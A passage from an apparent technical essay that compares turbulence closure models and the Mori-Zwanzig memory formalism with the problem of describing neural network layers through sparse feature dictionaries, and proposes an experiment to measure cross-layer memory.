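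One remedy is to train closure models inside the simulation, so that they learn from the flow they produce. According to Sanderse and colleagues, this tends to make them more stable. *Finding Closure Terms Directly from Coarse Data for 2D Turbulent Flow* (2021) aims to reproduce the evolution of the smoothed flow rather than match the true subgrid stresses. Training inside the simulation is demanding, however. In *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, Suriyanarayanan (2026) explains that it requires calculating gradients through the whole simulation, which many existing programs cannot do without major changes. Sanderse and colleagues also describe a less demanding option, adding noise to the training data so that the model learns to handle imperfect inputs.

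Both remedies should be easier to apply to networks, which already support gradient calculations and have dozens of layers rather than thousands of time steps. But Sanderse and colleagues note that a closure model trained through the simulation also learns to correct the errors of the particular grid and time step, which can limit its use elsewhere. This problem matters more for interpretability, because dictionaries trained together could likewise learn to cancel one another's errors. The substituted network would then predict the right tokens, but individual latents would no longer describe what their own layers compute.

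### Where the comparison fails

Smoothing a flow removes variables, while a feature description usually has more variables than the activation. Bardina and colleagues reduced simulations with 64 or 128 points in each direction to 16, which removed at least 63 of every 64 points. Many detailed flows produce the same smoothed flow, so the smoothed flow doesn't determine which one is present. If h = Wf holds exactly, the features determine the activation, and nothing corresponds to an unresolved eddy. Interference is then a complicated interaction among resolved variables. The closure problem in turbulence is therefore a better model for the part of the activation that a trained dictionary misses than for interference between known features.

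Agdestein and Sanderse measured how well the resolved variables determine the subgrid stress. They grouped points with similar local velocity gradients and averaged the true stress in each group. No formula that uses only the local gradient can predict the stress better than this average, which still had an error of about 44 percent. The neural networks had nearly reached that limit, so larger networks with the same inputs could not have helped much. Yet a formula with seven fitted constants came within half a percentage point of the limit. In turbulence, the local resolved variables do not determine what happens next, but a very short law does almost as well as any law using those variables could. Exact features in a network would have the opposite problem, since they would determine the next state through a law that might be far too long to read.

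The same measurement on latents would be valuable because it would separate information that the latents lack from mistakes in the law. The measurement worked for the fluid because symmetry reduces the normalised local gradient to four independent numbers. Dividing each into 16 ranges makes 65,536 groups, few enough to fill with data. If thousands of latents were divided this way, almost every token would be in a group of its own.

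Symmetry helps fluid dynamicists in other ways too. The laws of fluid motion are the same for observers moving at different constant speeds, and rotating a flow rotates its stresses. Mass and momentum are also conserved. A closure model with these constraints built in has much less to learn. Agdestein and Sanderse found that networks with built-in rotational symmetry reached the 44 percent limit with 25 times fewer parameters than an unconstrained network, but did not get below it. Similar reasoning partly explains the form of Smagorinsky's formula, because Δ²|S| has the units of a viscosity.

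No comparable laws are known to constrain the features of a trained language model. Rotating the residual stream only changes the coordinates and does not constrain how one feature affects another. Each layer also has its own weights, whereas the same equations apply throughout a fluid and at all times.

Small eddies in a fluid disturb large ones whether or not the result is useful, but training penalises interference that makes a network's predictions worse. Harmful interference in a network may therefore be smaller than it would be if features overlapped at random. But training only reduces interference that raises the loss on the training data, so the remaining interference could still do harm on unusual inputs. Training also doesn't reduce the errors of a dictionary that someone fits to the finished network.

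The standard of success also differs. Turbulence is chaotic, so a simulation soon stops matching the real flow eddy by eddy, however good the closure model is. Engineers can still use the simulation if it accurately predicts quantities such as average drag or the distribution of energy. But a feature-level law that produced realistic latents and failed to predict the network's answer to a given prompt would not explain that answer.

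### Separation of scales

Closure works best when the unresolved variables change over much shorter distances and times than the resolved ones. In air at ground level, a molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, while the smallest eddies in an ordinary wind are around a millimetre across. The molecules settle into a predictable average state long before an eddy changes, so a single number, the viscosity, can represent their effect on the flow.

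Turbulent eddies have no such gap. They come in a continuous range of sizes, and the largest unresolved eddies are only slightly smaller than the smallest resolved ones. Bardina and colleagues assume that most of the energy passes between these two groups. In one of their simulations, the unresolved part of the flow contained more than half of the turbulent energy. Eddy-viscosity models use the formula for molecular viscosity without the separation of scales that justifies it. Without that separation, energy sometimes flows from small eddies to large ones, which Smagorinsky's model rules out. This happened at 22 percent of points in the reference flow of Agdestein and Sanderse.

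Networks seem closer to turbulence than to a gas in this respect. The effectiveness of virtual weights declines continuously over many orders of magnitude, and widening the dictionary keeps yielding more latents, with no obvious stopping point. Choosing which weights or latents to keep is therefore like choosing a filter width.

A coarse description can be useful even though it needs a closure model. The Navier–Stokes equations themselves need one, since they use viscosity to represent the effects of the molecules they leave out, and velocity and pressure are still suitable variables for studying a river. Large-eddy simulation is also useful, although its closure is less accurate. In the comparison by Agdestein and Sanderse, the full simulation took about 9,800 seconds, and the coarse ones were 60 to 900 times faster. A coarse description needs a correction that can be computed from its own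 variables and is accurate enough for the purpose.

Feature dictionaries do not yet have a closure. Engels and colleagues probably came closest, with linear maps that predicted a dictionary's error from earlier reconstructions and explained at most 10 percent of it. In turbulence, the best models based on local gradients have an error of 44 percent in the subgrid stress, which means they capture about 80 percent of its squared size. By the same calculation, Smagorinsky's model captures only about 7 percent, but it still improves the simulation because the part it captures includes the loss of energy. A low figure is therefore not decisive, but nobody has tested whether the predictable part of a dictionary's error matters as much to the layers that follow.

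## Mori-Zwanzig memory terms and network depth

A closure model for turbulence usually estimates the effect of the omitted variables from the present values of the ones it keeps. Earlier values can help too, because they influenced the omitted variables. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, which Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori developed in the 1960s, shows exactly how a reduced description depends on its own past. If we treat a network's layers as time steps, the past of one layer's latents is the latents at earlier layers.

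### Eliminating one of two variables

Suppose a system has two variables, r and u, and a prime marks the value one step later:

r′ = 0.9r + 0.2u

u′ = 0.3r + 0.5u

An observer keeps r and wants a law for it that doesn't mention u. At each step, u keeps half its value and gains 0.3 times r, so after n steps it is

u_n = 0.3 (r_{n−1} + 0.5 r_{n−2} + 0.25 r_{n−3} + …) + 0.5ⁿ u₀

Substituting this into the first equation gives

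r_{n+1} = 0.9 r_n + (0.06 r_{n−1} + 0.03 r_{n−2} + 0.015 r_{n−3} + …) + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ u₀

where the sum in brackets runs back to r₀. The first part, 0.9 r_n, is the streaming term (or Markovian term), which depends only on the present. The sum in brackets is the memory term. Its first weight is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because r changes u and u then changes r. Each extra step spent in u halves the weight. The last part is the noise term. Nothing in this system is random, but physicists rarely know the starting values of the variables they omit, so they usually treat their effect as random.

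The table starts the system from r = 1 and u = 0, which makes the noise term zero.

| Step | Exact r | Streaming term only | Streaming term and first memory weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.729 | 0.837 |
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.349 | 0.640 |

The memoryless law predicts that r shrinks by 10 percent at every step, but in the long run r grows by about 1.6 percent per step. The prediction is wrong because the streaming term captures the direct effect of r on itself exactly but leaves out its indirect effect through u.

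How much memory a description needs depends on which quantities it keeps. If the observer had kept r + 0.387u instead of r, the next value would always be about 1.016 times the present value, so this combination is closed and needs no memory.

The past can also enter the law in a different way. The present and previous values of r reveal what u was, since u_{n−1} = (r_n − 0.9 r_{n−1})/0.2. Using this to eliminate u gives

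r_{n+1} = 1.4 r_n − 0.39 r_{n−1}

This law is also exact, but it needs only one earlier value and no starting value of u. Lin, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Regression-Based Projection for Learning Mori-Zwanzig Operators*, warn that a law can depend on the past without being a Mori-Zwanzig law. The memory weights in a Mori-Zwanzig law must satisfy a condition linking them to the errors of the shorter-memory laws. Here the Mori-Zwanzig weights are 0.9, 0.06, 0.03 and so on, while 1.4 and −0.39 come from using the past to reconstruct the hidden variable.

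### Projection operators

Elimination by substitution works here because the equations are linear. For general systems, the formalism uses a projection operator, P, which takes any function of the full state and returns a function of the resolved variables alone. Applying P twice must give the same result as applying it once. Its complement, Q, returns the part of the function that P removes.

The simplest common choice of P sets the unresolved variables to zero, which produced the streaming term 0.9r. Mori's projection takes the linear function of the resolved variables that fits best on average over some distribution of states. Zwanzig's projection takes the conditional expectation, which is the function's average over all full states with the same resolved values. *A Priori Estimation of Memory Effects in Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* describes this as the orthogonal projection onto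 all functions of the resolved variables, so no other function of those variables has a smaller average squared error.

A better projection can shrink the memory terms for the same system. Suppose u is typically about half of r, with deviations that are uncorrelated with r. Mori's projection then replaces u with 0.5r, and the streaming term becomes 0.9r + 0.1r = r. The memory weights fall to 0.01, 0.004, 0.0016 and so on, which add up to about 0.017 instead of 0.12, because the streaming term now includes the part of u that can be predicted from r.

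For a system that moves in discrete steps, Lin and colleagues write the general result as

g_{n+1} = Ω₀(g_n) + Ω₁(g_{n−1}) + … + Ω_n(g₀) + W_n

where g_n stands for the resolved variables at step n, Ω₀ gives the streaming term, the other Ωs give the memory term, and W_n is the noise term. Mori (1965), in *Transport, Collective Motion, and Brownian Motion*, wrote the equations of motion of a many-particle system in the continuous-time version of this form. He presented it as a generalisation of the Langevin equation, which describes a particle that friction slows down and random collisions jostle.

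The equation is exact, but usually no easier to solve than the original system. Calculating the memory and noise terms requires following the part of the unresolved dynamics that remains after applying Q at every step. In the two-variable system, that means repeatedly multiplying by 0.5. In *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026) derive similar formulas for any linear system in continuous time, with matrix exponentials in place of the powers of 0.5. They note that for nonlinear systems these terms generally have no exact formula, and that computing them typically requires solving the full system.

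Researchers therefore look for approximations. In *Optimal prediction with memory*, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman draw the unknown starting values from a probability distribution and average over their effects using conditional expectations. *Kernel-based Prediction of Non-Markovian Time Series* (2020) shows that researchers can sometimes avoid calculating the memory terms. If P is the conditional expectation given the initial resolved state, the noise term averages to zero, and the remaining terms give the best forecast of the later state from the initial one. This forecast is a regression function, so researchers can estimate it directly from recorded data.

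### Dropping or shortening the memory

The memory term disappears if the unresolved variables don't affect the resolved ones, as in a strongly lumpable Markov chain, or if the resolved variables don't affect the unresolved ones. In the two-variable system, for example, replacing 0.3 by 0 makes every memory weight zero. But u still affects r through the noise term, and earlier values of r still help to predict the next one because they reveal u. So even if a law's memory term is zero, a record of the past may allow better predictions than the law does.

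If the memory of the unresolved variables decays quickly and the resolved ones change slowly, the memory term can become a correction to the streaming term. When r hardly changes between steps, the earlier values in the sum are nearly equal to r_n, so the memory term is about 0.12 r_n. The corrected law is r′ = 1.02r, which is close to the true long-run growth of 1.6 percent per step. But when u starts at 0, the corrected law predicts 1.061 at the third step, while the true value is 0.867 because u has not yet built up.

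A third possibility is to keep only recent memory. *Learning reduced systems via deep neural networks with memory* (2020) assumes that the past has negligible influence beyond some finite time, and trains a neural network on the recent history alone. Cutting the memory too short can give the wrong long-run behavior, because several small weights can matter together. In the two-variable system, keeping the first two memory weights gives coefficients that add up to 0.99, so r still shrinks in the long run when it should grow. Including the third weight raises the sum to 1.005, and r grows.

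*Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, a philosophical study of coarse-graining in physics, similarly distinguishes projecting a system from obtaining a self-contained law for it. After the projection, two more steps are needed to get an equation that depends only on the present coarse state. In the two-variable system, these would be neglecting the contribution of the initial u and replacing the memory with a correction to the present coefficient. How well these steps work depends on how much the description leaves out. In *Non-Markovian optimal prediction*, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman point out that a description that leaves out a lot needs memory to be a good approximation.

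### The formalism applied to layers

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, apply the formalism to neural networks by treating layers as time steps. In the main version of their model, each layer computes

X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + ξ_n

where X_n is the activation after n layers, F_n is the function that the next layer computes, and ξ_n is random noise that the researcher may add. Different layers can have different functions and different projections, which a trained network requires.

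They don't follow the activation itself through the network. Most of their analysis concerns the function q_n(x), which is the expected final output of the network if the activation n layers before the end is x. For a network with L layers, q₀ therefore reads the output from the last activation, and q_L is the whole function from input to output. An operator G turns q_n into q_{n+1} by going back one layer towards the input. Their equation is

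q_{n+1} = G P q_n + G Φ(n,0) Q q₀ + G Σ_{m<n} Φ(n,m) P q_m

with the streaming, noise and memory terms in that order. Φ(n,m) applies G and then Q once for each layer between m and n. It therefore does the same job as the repeated factor of 0.5 in the two-variable system. The noise term here is separate from the noise ξ_n. It vanishes if the output is a linear function of the last activation and P keeps all linear functions.

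Memory fades with depth if each application of G followed by Q shrinks every function by at least a fixed factor:

‖QG‖² ≤ κ, with κ < 1

The squared size of Φ(n,0) is then at most κⁿ. If κ is 0.25, for example, the remaining influence at least halves at every layer and falls to a thousandth after ten. One could then keep only a few of the terms and replace a deep network with a shallower one.

Venturi and Li guarantee this condition for every possible choice of weights by adding enough noise. Each layer's function has outputs between −1 and 1, and the noise is uniform between −b_n and b_n for each neuron. In a network with 100 neurons per layer, making κ equal to 10⁻⁴ at the first noisy layer requires b₀ to be about 0.55. But the amount of noise that their bound requires increases with depth, and for very wide layers it approaches

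b_n = n + ½

By n = 10, the noise ranges from −10.5 to 10.5, more than ten times the largest value the layer can produce. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a particular network's memory may decay much faster than this suggests. Still, the theorem mostly covers networks in which the noise is much larger than the signal, and ordinary language models run without added noise.

In their example without noise, Venturi and Li trained a very small network, with two layers of 20 neurons each, to reproduce a wavy curve with one input and one output. They used a projection that keeps only linear functions plus a constant, and they forced the second layer's weights to stay small. The neurons compute tanh, which is almost a straight line for small inputs, so the second layer became nearly linear. The part that the projection missed was only 0.00075 times the size of the output function.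 Merging the second layer into the output weights then reduces the number of parameters from 480 to 61. They acknowledge that ordinary training, without limits on the weights, doesn't guarantee a small memory term.

In this example, a network without memory doesn't need its second layer, because the projection keeps only linear functions of the activation. A description in terms of features could have no memory even if the network needed all its layers, because each layer's features could depend nonlinearly on the previous layer's. The fading-memory theorem also doesn't directly show how the latents at layer 7 depend on those at layer 5, because q_n runs backwards from the output. Venturi and Li give a matching forward equation for the probabilities of different activations and expect similar results for it.

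### Memory between layers of latents

A sparse encoder isn't a projection operator. It applies a ReLU or a similar threshold, and encoding the decoder's reconstruction generally gives different latents from encoding the original activation. But the formalism requires only a projection on functions of the activation. For any function v, one can define

(Pv)(h) = average of v over the activations with the same latents as h

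This is the conditional expectation given the latents. It works for any encoder, and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. The average requires a distribution of activations, such as the one ordinary text produces, so the memory terms also depend on the text.

Let z₅, z₆ and z₇ be the latents at three successive layers, covering every position that matters. The streaming term for z₇ is its average given z₆, which is the one-layer law that predicts z₇ from z₆ with the least squared error. The first memory term is the average error of this law given z₅. The next is the average of the remaining error given z₄, and so on. The noise term is the error left after using the earliest layer in the description.

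For example, suppose a property of the text has value 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The dictionary at layer 5 has a latent for it, the one at layer 6 misses it completely, and a latent at layer 7 copies it. The best prediction of the layer 7 latent from z₆ alone is ½, which has an average squared error of 0.25. The error is +½ when the property is present and −½ when it is absent. Since z₅ contains the property's value, the memory term removes the whole error.

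The information that z₅ adds has to pass through layer 6, because the activation there determines everything that follows. It is in the reconstruction error, which is still part of layer 7's input. If the dictionary at layer 6 were perfect, z₅ would add nothing. But Zhuo and colleagues found that current dictionaries miss much more in some layers than in others, so the latents at a well-described layer could help predict what happens after a badly described one. If every dictionary misses a property, earlier latents can predict its effects only through other properties that tend to occur with it.

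The residual stream may make this kind of memory last. A component that a dictionary misses stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. In the two-variable system, this corresponds to u keeping all of its value at each step instead of half. The memory weights then stay at 0.06 instead of fading. Venturi and Li's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each layer's output, apart from the noise, stays between −1 and 1, while the values in a residual stream have no such limit.

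Using the whole history also makes closure trivial if the first layer's latents identify the tokens and their positions, because those latents then determine every later activation. The noise term is zero, and some function of the earlier latents removes all the errors of the one-layer law, though that function may be as complicated as the network itself.

A short memory would be more useful, but it also makes the law larger. With 100 active latents per token at each layer, a law that uses the current layer and four earlier ones has 500 active inputs per token. If each of the five dictionaries has 16,384 latents, even a linear law needs about 82,000 weights for every latent it predicts.

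Researchers have added memory to learned latents outside language models. *Mori-Zwanzig latent space Koopman closure for nonlinear autoencoder* (2023) trains a nonlinear autoencoder to describe a dynamical system with very few variables. A linear rule advances these variables in time, and a memory term corrects for what they omit, which keeps predictions accurate for longer. This shows that the approach can work with a nonlinear encoder. But the method was designed to use as few latents as possible, whereas a sparse dictionary has thousands, most of them inactive.

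### Cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues has the form of a law with memory, although they did not derive it from projection operators. It reconstructs an MLP's output from latents at the same layer, which correspond to the streaming term, and latents at earlier layers, which correspond to the memory term.

Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work that trained a general-purpose network with memory and described what it learned as Mori-Zwanzig memory, without checking that the memory terms had the required relation to the errors. The same criticism applies to treating the advantage of cross-layer transcoders over single-layer ones as a measurement of memory. Training a cross-layer transcoder adjusts all its contributions together, so the contribution from layer 5 is not necessarily a correction to the best prediction from layer 10. It may instead replace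 a chain of intermediate latents, as with the Copenhagen latents. The original network could have passed that information through every layer in a form that single-layer dictionaries can record.

In the closest measurement, by Engels and colleagues, linear maps from earlier reconstructions explained at most 10 percent of a dictionary's error. This suggests a linear law with a short memory would recover little of what one dictionary misses. But they did not test nonlinear laws or latents from several layers back, and they predicted the whole error, including any part that has no effect on the next latents. Neither they nor Ameisen and colleagues measured how much earlier latents improve the prediction of later ones when the current latents are known.

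### A test with existing dictionaries

Such a measurement seems feasible with existing tools. The simplest place to try it is across a single MLP, where the residual stream x_mid at one position determines x_next at the same position, so attention doesn't complicate the result. A researcher would need dictionaries for x_mid, for x_next and for the residual stream one layer earlier. They could choose 500 latents at x_next and train three small networks of the same design to predict them, each from different inputs:

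1. the latents at x_mid
2. the latents at x_mid and those from the earlier layer
3. the full activation x_mid

If A, B and C are the three average squared errors on new documents, the share of the missing information that the earlier latents supply is roughly

(A − B) / (A − C)

Suppose the errors are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10. Adding the earlier latents then reduces the error by 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, or 30 percent. The other 0.14 depends on information that neither set of latents provides in a form the predictor can use.

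Part of the improvement from A to B could come from a weakness in the first predictor. The latents at x_mid might contain the relevant information in a form that a small network can't extract, while the earlier latents contain it in a simpler form. To check this, the researcher could replace x_mid with its reconstruction, Dz + c, before running the MLP. The latents z then determine x_next exactly, so any remaining advantage from the earlier latents must be due to the predictor's limitations. If the advantage is as large as before, the experiment provides no evidence of memory.

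The researcher could then add latents from two, three or more layers back. If each further layer reduces the error by much less than the one before, a short memory would be enough for most purposes. To estimate the Mori-Zwanzig terms themselves, the researcher would use Lin and colleagues' recursive method, which first fits a law to the present state, then fits the remaining errors to one earlier state at a time. Lin and colleagues developed the method for systems whose rules stay the same over time, so a network would need a separate fit for each layer.

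An intervention could test whether the reconstruction error carries the remembered information. A researcher would first train a map that predicts the error at x_mid from the earlier latents. They would then take two tokens with similar latents at x_mid but different earlier ones, and swap only the predicted parts of their errors. Finally, they would check that the swap left the latents at x_mid nearly unchanged and see whether the latents at x_next changed as the second predictor predicts.
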